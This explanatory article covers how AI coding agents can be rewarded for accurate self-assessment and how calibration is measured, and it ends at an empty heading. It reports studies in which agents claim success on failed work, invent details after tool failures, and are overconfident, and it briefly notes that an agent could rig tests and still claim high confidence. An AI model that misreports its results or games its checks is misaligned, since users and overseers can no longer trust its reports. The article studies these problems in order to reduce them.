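# Rewarding AI agents for accurately judging whether their own work succeeds

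## What it means to reward an agent's self-assessment

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by reading files, running commands and checking the output until it submits a result. People who give work to an agent need to know whether they can rely on the result, and the agent's closing message is usually their first evidence. Developers can train the agent to write that message accurately, as well as to do the work. They ask it for a self-assessment (a statement of how likely its work is to be correct, or of which parts are complete), compare this with later test results, and reward the agent when the two agree. The idea predates today's agents. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) showed that large models could learn to predict which questions they could answer, though their confidence became less reliable on unfamiliar material.

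Suppose a coding agent gets a bug report saying that search results in Open Library, an online book catalogue, leave out one of a book's identifiers. The agent finds the list of fields that a search fetches by default, adds the missing identifier, and writes a small test that checks the list. The test passes, and the agent reports that it is done. But the submitted work also has to pass hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works. These run a real search and check the response. The identifier is still missing because the response is assembled by a separate function that the agent didn't change.

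*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a real patch, much like this one, that failed. One reviewing agent gave it an 85% chance of being correct. A second, told to look for bugs, found the function that drops the field and gave it 25%.

Coding agents often submit work that fails, even after it passes their own tests. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed thousands of recorded runs by open-weight coding agents and found that hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests had passed. Submitting a patch is an even weaker sign of success. In *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), GPT-5, a 2025 model, tried 50 tasks five times each. It submitted a patch in all 250 runs and fixed the bug in 44% of them. On 19 of the tasks, all five patches failed.

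### How training scores an attempt

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and its score is the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, outlines the process for bug fixing. The agent works in a sandbox with no internet connection, issuing commands and seeing the output of each before issuing the next, until it submits. Tests then determine the reward.

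The reward rule is usually strict. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model with a typical version of it. The agent reads the bug report and the code, then writes a patch. The patch receives a reward of 1 if it passes every hidden test, including those that check that existing behaviour still works, and 0 otherwise. (*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) examines rewarding the share of tests that pass instead.) The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for all eight. If three of eight Open Library patches pass, the average is 0.375, so the algorithm makes what the agent did in those three attempts more likely and what it did in the other five less likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical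 and the model learns nothing from the task.

The reward depends only on the patch, so the agent's closing message does not affect it. Suppose two attempts submit the same incorrect one-line change, but one ends with "done" and the other with "this probably does not work". Both score 0, and both would score 1 if the change were correct.

This reward does not depend on the agent's message, so it does not favour a false "done" either. It does favour submitting something over submitting nothing. A patch with one chance in twenty of passing earns 0.05 on average and an empty submission earns 0, so the agent does better by always submitting a patch. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make the general point that under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess beats an admission of uncertainty however poor the odds. Damani,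 Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the same point about training, where rewarding a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer encourages overconfident guessing.

### Adding a second reward

The alternative keeps everything above and scores the statement too.

1. The agent works on the task and submits its patch, as before.
2. Without seeing any hidden result, it states a confidence, which is a number from 0 to 1 for the chance that the work succeeds. On a job with several parts it can instead list the parts it has finished.
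3. The hidden tests run, and the patch earns its 1 or 0.
4. A second reward compares the statement with the result. It is high when strong confidence goes with a pass or strong doubt goes with a failure, and low when the two disagree.
5. The training algorithm combines both rewards and adjusts the model.

If one of the two attempts with the same failing patch states a 0.85 probability of success and the other states 0.2, neither gets a reward for the work, but the one that stated 0.2 gets a higher reward for its self-assessment. Training therefore tends to make low estimates more likely for similar work. An attempt that repairs the search response and states 0.85 should still get a higher total reward than either. Whether it does depends on how the developer weights the reward for the work and the reward for the self-assessment, since a bad weighting can give an agent more reward for submitting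 broken work and predicting failure.

The labels take almost no extra work, because the training run has to test the patches anyway. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used this method on a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent made six attempts at each task and stated its confidence at every step, and the attempt's eventual success or failure served as the label for all its steps. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed tasks no less often than before. The experiment covered only one small model in simple environments, with a single training run for each version of the reward, but it shows that the method works with an agent that takes many actions before anyone knows the outcome.

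### Being right, knowing it, saying it, declining

Everyday talk about a "reliable" assistant runs several separate abilities together, and the second reward acts on only some of them.

Whether a patch is correct is separate from whether the agent judges it correctly, so an agent can get better at fixing bugs without getting better at telling which of its fixes failed. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that roughly the same has happened with factual questions, where models have improved mostly by encoding more facts and much less by distinguishing the facts they have from the ones they lack.

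Knowing whether the patch is correct is a property of the agent. It means only that something in the model's processing differs between its successes and its failures, so that a statement could draw on the difference. Training does not always find the right difference. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training material, the trained confidence followed accuracy. On less similar questions, it followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model's answers concentrated on one option. A model that reliably picks the same wrong option is perfectly consistent. Coding agents also repeat their errors. When an agent in Mehta's experiments failed a task five times out of five, its five patches were far more alike than patches for unrelated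 tasks. Mehta reads this as the same misinterpretation repeated. If every attempt at the Open Library bug goes to the same wrong list, confidence based on consistency will not reveal the error.

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) divides honesty into self-knowledge and self-expression. The distinction matters because a model may have a usable internal sign of failure and still output "done". *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) draws a related distinction between stating what one believes, which is honesty, and stating what is objectively true. The second reward doesn't fit neatly on either side of this distinction, because it depends on the statement and the test result, not on the agent's belief. An agent with no internal sign that the search response was wrong loses as much reward as one that had such a sign and reported success anyway. A well-designed reward can still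 give an agent the most reward on average for stating its best available estimate. Some false reports can be identified without a reward formula. *FrogNano* (2026), for instance, treats a closing message that claims passing tests, when the record of the run shows none, as a reporting fault separate from any manipulation of the score.

Declining means submitting nothing or answering "I don't know". It reduces errors but also loses useful work. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, from 2025, compares two models of that time on short factual questions. One declined 52% of them, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The other declined 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The second model scores higher on accuracy alone, even though it made nearly three times as many errors. But declining whenever in doubt loses correct answers too. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model that erred on 25% of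 its answers had to discard 52% of its correct ones to bring the errors down to 5%. They propose expressing uncertainty as a third option. The case for this seems even stronger for code, because a half-finished fix with a warning, such as a confidence of 0.2, gives the reviewer more to work with than an empty submission.

Coding agents are not good at declining to act. Mehta also gave four models reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, so the correct response was to leave the code alone. Every model edited the correct code in at least 60% of its runs.

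### Calibration, discrimination and base rate

The base rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and it depends on both the model and the tasks. When Kaddour and colleagues ran three models on 100 difficult software tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex had a base rate of 35% and another model had a base rate of 22%.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success rates. An agent is well calibrated if about 70% of the patches it rates at 70% pass, and the same holds at other confidence levels. GPT-5.2-Codex was poorly calibrated when it reviewed finished patches from the same model. Its average confidence was 73%, more than double the actual pass rate.

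Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its average level. An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating well, or the reverse. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to decide which answers to check. An agent that states 0.9 for every patch that passes and 0.8 for every patch that fails is terribly calibrated if most patches fail, but a reviewer who noticed the pattern could sort the patches perfectly.

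Calibration is much easier to repair than discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical rescaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's stated confidence after the fact, and the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of rescaling doesn't change the order in which the patches are ranked, and that order was poor. A randomly chosen success ranked above a randomly chosen failure about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With only 100 tasks, that result is compatible with no discrimination at all.

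An agent that starts at 73% and learns to output 35% on every task will earn much more of the second reward than before, and its calibration will look excellent, even though it has learned only its base rate and nothing about any particular patch.

### What the method can and cannot do

The first use is to reduce false success claims. If the agent states a confidence of 0.2 in the Open Library patch, nobody will close the bug report just because the agent said "done". The second use is to direct human attention. Kaddour and colleagues describe sending low-confidence patches to human reviewers and accepting high-confidence ones automatically, which would be reckless with agents that haven't been trained to report their confidence accurately. Across all the models and methods they tried, 62% of the predictions on failing patches were 0.7 or higher, so a team that accepted every patch at or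 above 0.7 would have let most of the failures through.

Rewarding an agent for accurate self-assessment does not necessarily improve its work. Damani and colleagues trained one model on question answering with the usual reward and another with an added reward for accurate confidence. The first answered 63.0% of questions correctly and the second 62.1%. Users of the second model therefore get about as many wrong answers, but with more accurate confidence estimates.

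The second reward also does not stop an agent from exploiting the tests. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to filter the commands an agent may run, partly so that it cannot "win" by sabotaging the test setup. Rewarding self-assessment does not replace that filter, because an agent that rigs the tests and states a 0.99 probability of success collects both rewards in full.

Even when the tests are applied honestly, the agent is trained to predict whether its work will pass them, and work can pass and still be wrong. *SWE-Gate* (2026) ran further checks, based on review requirements, on 644 patches that had passed their functional tests, and 221 of them failed. If the hidden tests for the Open Library bug had checked only the list of fetched fields, the one-line patch would have passed and a confidence of 0.85 would have scored well, even though the identifier would still be missing from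 the search results.

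## Measuring whether claims of success are accurate

Checking whether a confidence of 0.85 is accurate takes many patches, because each patch either passes or fails. Researchers usually summarise the results with three scores: the Brier score, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the AUROC. Which of two agents looks better can depend on the score used, as a small invented example shows.

### Three scores for ten patches

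An agent submits ten patches. It states a confidence of 0.9 for five of them, and three of those pass the hidden tests. It states 0.5 for the other five, and one passes. Four patches out of ten pass, so the base rate is 0.4.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of patches, cᵢ is the confidence in patch i, and yᵢ is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. A patch with confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it passes and 0.81 if it fails. A patch with confidence 0.5 adds 0.25 either way. The sum for all ten patches is 2.90, so the Brier score is 0.29.

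To compute ECE, the analyst sorts the patches into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that passed, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |pass rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of patches in bin b. The pass rate was 60% for patches at 0.9 and 20% for patches at 0.5. Both gaps are 0.3, so ECE is 0.30.

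AUROC depends only on order. The analyst pairs every patch that passed with every patch that failed and counts how often the pass received the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Four passes and six failures make 24 pairs. The pass has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the two are tied in 10, and the failure has the higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

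Now suppose the agent had submitted the same ten patches but stated its confidence differently.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one group, 0.5 for the other | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 for every patch | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for one group, 0.2 for the other | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

An agent that always states the base rate has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original agent, even though its AUROC is no better than chance. ECE is the same in the last two rows, and AUROC is the same in the first and last. The Brier score differs across all three rows, but it isn't enough on its own, because agents with different flaws can get the same score. An agent that stated 0.8 and 0.4 for the two groups would score 0.24, the same as the agent that always states the base rate, but it would have the original agent's ranking ability and a milder form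 of its overconfidence.

AUROC and ECE also favor different methods in real results. Damani and colleagues estimated a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, and got an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. Their model trained to state its confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.03. The first method looks slightly better at ranking, but its calibration is much worse.

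*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of metric for evaluating a verifier can determine whether training works. The paper compared two verifiers, which are separate models that score a coding agent's finished work. Both raised the success rate by almost the same amount when used to pick the best of many attempts. But the worse verifier had an AUROC, which measures ranking, 0.095 lower than the other's, and three times the ECE, which measures calibration error. Reinforcement learning improved smoothly when the better verifier supplied the reward and collapsed when the worse one did. Because the verifiers differed in both ranking and calibration, the comparison can't show which caused the collapse, but picking the best attempt had revealed neither difference.

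### What the Brier score adds together

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Reliability is the average squared gap between the confidence stated for a group and that group's pass rate. Despite the name, lower reliability is better. Both gaps are 0.3, so reliability is 0.09. Resolution is the average squared distance of the groups' pass rates from the base rate. The pass rates of 0.6 and 0.2 are each 0.2 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.04. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.09 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.29.

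*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) concludes from this that a forecast is useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability term. The original agent fails this test. Its confidence values carry some information about which patches work, but its overconfidence raises its Brier score more than that information lowers it. The calculation is this simple only because the agent used just two confidence values. When every patch has its own value, the analyst has to choose how to group them, and *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that researchers still dispute the exact form of the three terms.

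Resolution also doesn't depend on whether the higher probabilities go to successes or failures. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who states 0 for every success and 1 for every failure and gets the highest possible resolution. If the agent in the ten-patch example swapped its two values, its resolution would stay at 0.04, but its AUROC would fall from 0.71 to 0.29.

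The uncertainty term depends only on how often the work succeeds, which makes raw Brier scores hard to compare across models or task sets. With a base rate of 50%, an agent that always states the base rate scores 0.25. With a base rate of 5%, it scores under 0.05, which looks excellent. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, therefore report a skill score:

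Skill = (base-rate Brier − actual Brier) / base-rate Brier

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always states the base rate scores 0. The original agent scores −0.21, and the version that states 0.6 and 0.2 scores +0.17. Small positive scores can be respectable. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

### Why ECE is hard to estimate

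ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins. An agent might be more confident in the group that does worse, stating 0.2 for the group in which three of five patches pass and 0.6 for the group in which one of five passes. If the groups are in separate bins, the gap between confidence and pass rate is 0.4 in each, so the ECE is 0.4. If all ten patches are in one bin, the average confidence and the pass rate are both 0.4, so the ECE is 0.

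Small samples cause the opposite problem, making a perfectly calibrated agent look miscalibrated. An agent may correctly give five patches a 0.6 chance of passing and another five a 0.2 chance, but the groups won't always have exactly three passes and one pass. Its ECE would average about 0.15 instead of zero.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same effect at a more realistic sample size. In a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated image classifier, each with 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins, the measured calibration error was consistently large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave better estimates than equal-width bins, and the best number of bins grew with the sample. Studies of coding agents often have few tasks (Kaddour and colleagues had 100), so a difference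 of a few hundredths in ECE between two agents may well be noise.

ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Kaddour and colleagues report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus the actual success rate. When agents reviewed finished patches, Gemini 3 Pro was overconfident by 55 percentage points, predicting 77% success against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 34 points. Neither model is current. This measure doesn't require grouping predictions into bins, but overconfidence on some tasks cancels out underconfidence on others.

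*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids bins in a different way. It defines calibration error as how much the score would improve if the confidences were adjusted in the best possible way. Changing 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.2 improves the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.20, and the difference of 0.09 is again the reliability term. The method learns the adjustment on one part of the data and measures the improvement on another, so on average it underestimates the calibration error.

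### Correcting confidence after the fact

The usual way to restate confidence is Platt scaling. The developer collects past confidences with their outcomes and fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, w and b:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w × old confidence + b))

Fitting the curve to the ten patches gives w ≈ 4.48 and b ≈ −3.63. The curve maps 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.2. The AUROC stays the same as long as w is positive.

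Spiess and colleagues applied Platt scaling to three code models, all now old, and the average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.32 to 0.03. Much of that improvement did not help distinguish correct code from incorrect code. When GPT-3.5 stated its confidence in single lines of code, scaling lowered its Brier score from 0.43 to 0.22, which is what it would have scored by stating the base rate every time. Its stated confidence contained almost no information about whether the code was correct, so scaling moved every value to roughly the base rate. Spiess and colleagues call this bucket collapse, and they omit the ECE wherever the skill score is below 0.05.

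*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks for collapse by counting how many of ten equal bins contain any rescaled confidences. It also fits separate curves to clusters of similar code changes, because a model may be overconfident about one kind of change and not another. Across 14 models, this lowered calibration error more than a single curve did, mostly on changes requested by code reviewers. The confidences came from the probabilities of individual words and symbols in the code, so the method needs access to the model's internals.

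Platt scaling needs labelled outcomes from the kind of work the agent will do. Spiess and colleagues found that it could need more than 64 of them before it helped. A curve fitted to one set of function-writing problems still worked on another, with the average skill score falling only from 0.14 to 0.12. But when they applied a curve fitted to line completion to function writing, the skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

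### When the agent only says "done"

Agents in ordinary use rarely state a number. They report that the task is done, or that it isn't, and two rates describe how far to trust them:

False-success rate = false "done" claims / all "done" claims

Disclosure rate = failures the agent admits / all failures

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted claims of success and admissions of failure in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, where a database shows whether the agent issued the refund or changed the booking. The agents succeeded in 8,146 and failed in 1,730. Of the failures, 616 ended with a claim of success, 753 with an admission, and 361 with something ambiguous. The disclosure rate was therefore 44%. If every successful conversation also ended with a claim of success, the false-success rate was 7% (616 of 8,762 claims). Advani reports a similarly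 named rate of 36%, which divides the 616 by the number of failures instead of the number of claims.

The false-success rate is the relevant measure for a customer who is told "your refund has been processed." A manager who relies on the agents to report problems needs the disclosure rate, and will miss more than half of those problems.

The false-success rate changes with how often the agent succeeds. An agent that says "done" every time has a false-success rate of 10% on tasks it completes nine times in ten, and 65% on tasks it completes 35% of the time. Its reports are equally uninformative in both cases, and its disclosure rate is 0 in both. *CURA* (2026) describes an agent that operated ordinary software through the screen and came close to this pattern. It failed 71 of 361 tasks, claimed completion in 64 of the failures and admitted none. Because it usually succeeded, only a little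 under a fifth of its completion claims were false, assuming that it also claimed completion on the tasks it completed.

Conversely, agents with similar false-success rates can behave differently. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites that the researchers had tampered with, for instance by forging a message that a product return had gone through. Four agents declared completion in 99–100% of runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% of those had failed, so its claims were about as trustworthy as those of the best of the four. It made false claims in about 36% of all runs, compared with more than half for each of the others. However, a run without a declaration of completion isn't necessarily an admission of failure, since the agent may have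 run out of steps.

Both rates look perfect for an agent that always reports failure, so evaluations also need to measure the share of successes that an agent wrongly reports as failures.

Measuring accuracy also requires a rule for what counts as a claim of success. *Experience Rot* (2026) searches closing messages for words such as "done" or "updated" and excludes any that contain words such as "unable". By that rule, agents working from out-of-date notes reported success at the end of 347 of 348 failed runs. Advani used similar word patterns, and a hand check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them. Word matching can identify whether an agent claimed success, but checking whether the claim is true requires the database or the tests. When Advani asked five language models to read the conversations and pick out the false successes, no combination of model and instructions exceeded an AUROC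 of 0.65.

A message can also admit a failure and still mislead. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examined what six models reported after a tool had failed, and found false success in 22.8% of responses and invented details in 28.3%. The rate of false success also varied enormously with the scenario. For the first three models it was 85% where the prompt forced a choice between set answers and close to zero under neutral instructions. The tasks differed too, so the wording may not be the whole cause, but a single average for "how often agents lie about finishing" would conceal most of this. (Work that is only partly complete needs scores of its own, which come with the discussion of partial reports.)

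### Easy tasks and late steps

An agent's confidence can have a high AUROC even if it doesn't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task and succeeds in nine, then makes ten at a hard task and succeeds in one. It reports 0.9 confidence for every easy attempt and 0.1 for every hard one. Over all twenty attempts, the AUROC is 0.90 and the ECE is 0. But the agent's confidence can't help someone choose which of two patches for the same bug to merge, because it is identical for both.

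When an agent states a confidence at every step, differences in run length can make those confidences seem more informative than they are. Failing attempts often run longer than successful ones, so the late steps in a dataset belong mostly to failures. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the product of GPT-5.1's confidences over a run predicted success on ALFWorld's household tasks with an AUROC of 0.90–0.96, depending on the prompt. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92–0.94, and using one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96–0.99. The effect was weaker on a shopping task and small on simulated websites, where the real confidences predicted little anyway.

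Hathidara separates these influences with four versions of AUROC. All four label each step with the outcome of its attempt, as the training did, but they compare different steps. The last column gives the values over all steps for the ALFWorld agent before any confidence training.

| Measure | What it compares | What it removes | Untrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Every step of a successful attempt with every step of a failed one, across all tasks | Nothing | 0.74 |
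| Between-task | The same steps, after each step's confidence is replaced by the average for its task | Differences between attempts and steps within a task | 0.88 |
| Within-task | Successful and failed attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks | Task difficulty | 0.65 |
| Depth-matched within-task | Successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step number | Task difficulty and position in the attempt | 0.63 |

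This agent's confidence mostly reflected which tasks were hard. Hathidara also computed a baseline that uses only the step number and ranks earlier steps higher. Its pooled AUROC was 0.82, compared with the agent's 0.74, and within tasks it scored 0.75, compared with the agent's 0.65. When the comparison was restricted to the first three steps, the baseline fell to 0.50, while the agent's pooled AUROC was 0.69.

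The right measure depends on the decision. Between-task AUROC is useful for choosing which bug reports to give the agent, and depth-matched AUROC for deciding whether to stop an attempt halfway. Depth-matched AUROC is the hardest to estimate because it can only use tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Only 20 of Hathidara's 128 tasks qualified, and the 95% interval around the 0.63 estimate runs from 0.57 to 0.72.

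## How well models can tell that their own work is wrong

In the 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, researchers at Anthropic tested whether language models could judge their own answers. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked it to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". They took the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True), from the model's output probabilities, so the model didn't have to state its confidence in words.

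Without examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, became reasonably well calibrated on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and short programs. The answers it rated above 50% were correct much more often than its answers overall. But the examples mainly improved calibration and did little to improve discrimination between right and wrong answers. Models of every size also found it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models, which suggests that a capable model's mistakes are harder to spot, even for the model that made them.

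A second measure, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", used only the question. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question, counted the share that were right, and trained the model to predict that share. When the model was trained on trivia alone, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.69 on writing Python functions. Adding Python functions and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC on Python functions to 0.88. P(IK) also responded to new evidence, rising from 18% to 78% on an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia article.

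Much of this ability came from recognizing which questions are hard for any model. The researchers compared two models trained on different data. The first model's P(IK) averaged 46% on trivia questions that only it answered correctly, and 41% on questions that only the second model answered correctly. The corresponding difference for the second model was seven points. P(IK) therefore contained only a little information about what the particular model knew.

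Most of these models had learned only to predict text. The researchers also tested one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It looked badly calibrated, though a single adjustment to its output probabilities largely fixed that. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no such adjustment could repair.

### Training on correctness alone

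In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.31 to 0.36, even though the model got better at maths.

The paper traces this to what the training maximises, which is the total probability of the correct answers to a question x:

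J = Σ π(y | x), summed over all correct answers y

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces answer y. J can't exceed 1, and a model reaches 1 if it always answers correctly, whether it gives the same correct answer every time or divides its probability among several. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the best possible model puts all its probability on a single answer is therefore too strong. Still, the formula gives no credit for uncertainty, and a model that concentrates its probability on familiar problems may do the same on unfamiliar ones, where its most probable answer can be wrong.

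This argument is about the probabilities of answers, which can differ from the confidence a model states in words. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated values cluster on the same few numbers for correct and incorrect answers, even after training that rewards calibration.

Other kinds of training can also raise confidence in bad work. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compared two code models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Both became more confident in programs that failed. In OpenCoder's failing programs, the average probability of each token (a word fragment or symbol) rose from 0.87 to 0.92. OpenCoder's AUROC stayed near 0.5, while DeepSeek-Coder's rose from 0.44 to 0.57, so DeepSeek-Coder got slightly better at ranking its failures below its successes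 even though it became more confident in those failures.

### Estimating success on software tasks

Kaddour and colleagues tested three of the leading models of early 2026 on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's tasks are demanding; the average solution changes 107 lines across four files.

An agent wrote a patch for each task, and separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance that it would succeed. One saw only the task and the original code. Another followed the run and gave estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. A third saw the finished patch, and a fourth saw the same patch but was told to look for bugs first. All four could read the code but not change it, which kept them from learning the test results. None of them had written the patch, so the experiment shows what a model can infer from a patch or a transcript and may miss doubts that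 only the agent that wrote it had.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average confidence before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average confidence after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average confidence after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
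| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The overconfidence is far too large to be explained by sampling chance. It is much less certain that the models can tell their failures from their successes. The 95% intervals, shown in brackets, are wide because the study had only 100 tasks and, for Gemini, only 22 successes. Just one interval lies entirely above 0.5, and it barely does. The results are about as consistent with a model having no ability to pick out its failures as with it having a moderately useful ability.

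Seeing the finished patch did not help the models predict whether it would work. All three ranked the tasks by chance of success slightly better before the work than after it, although none of the differences is statistically significant. This may be because a plausible patch is reassuring. One task was to add a dark-mode option to qutebrowser, a web browser. The agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. The agent that saw the patch thought the logic seemed sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

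Models became less confident as they watched the work, but this did little to distinguish runs that succeeded from runs that failed. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. The drop was about as large on successful runs as on failed ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether the models favoured their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. But Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Favouritism can't explain the overconfidence, because the models were also overconfident about each other's patches.

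### Does looking for bugs add information?

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs improved calibration for all three models. The share of failing patches that received 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. This would be useful even if the instruction only made the agents gloomier, but then a developer could get the same benefit by lowering every estimate after the fact, without paying for a longer review. (The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch and the ordinary one $0.23.)

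To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues measured how much the instruction lowered confidence in patches that passed and in patches that failed. If the instruction adds information, it should lower confidence more for the patches that failed.

| | Drop on passing patches | Drop on failing patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
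| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the instruction lowered its estimates by nearly the same amount on passing and failing patches, and ordinary rescaling gave much better calibration. The drop on failing patches was twice as large as on passing ones for Claude, and more than three times as large for Gemini, so the search for bugs probably found real problems. Neither difference is statistically significant, and a larger study would be needed to confirm whether they are real.

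Asking several models for a second opinion did not solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models agreed on 87% of tasks about whether success or failure was more likely, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. When instructed to find bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

### Asking the agent that does the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and estimate their chance of success after every tool call. All ten were overconfident. Only four were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after their first step, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

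The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, whereas the Claude agent that watched from outside in Kaddour's experiment grew less confident. Both the models and the instructions differed. Kaddour's observer had to consider whether the run showed signs of confusion, which encourages doubt. Whether confidence rises or falls during a run may therefore depend as much on how the question is asked as on how the work is going.

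The Sonnet results also suggest that a model's confidence can distinguish success from failure better early in a run than later. Confidence rose quickly on tasks that ended in success and more slowly on tasks that ended in failure, so discrimination improved in the first steps. It then fell below its starting level as confidence in the failing runs caught up.

In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine small coding contracts. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and a model could decline any contract. Each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could complete. After its failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 declined more contracts and soon accepted only about half, which raised its profits. It had become more cautious in general but no better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned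 roughly nothing.

The contracts also provide some evidence that models act on their stated confidence. The models usually accepted a contract when their stated chance of success was above a certain threshold and declined when it was below. Their estimates were too high, but their decisions were sensible given those estimates.

### Certainty in generated code

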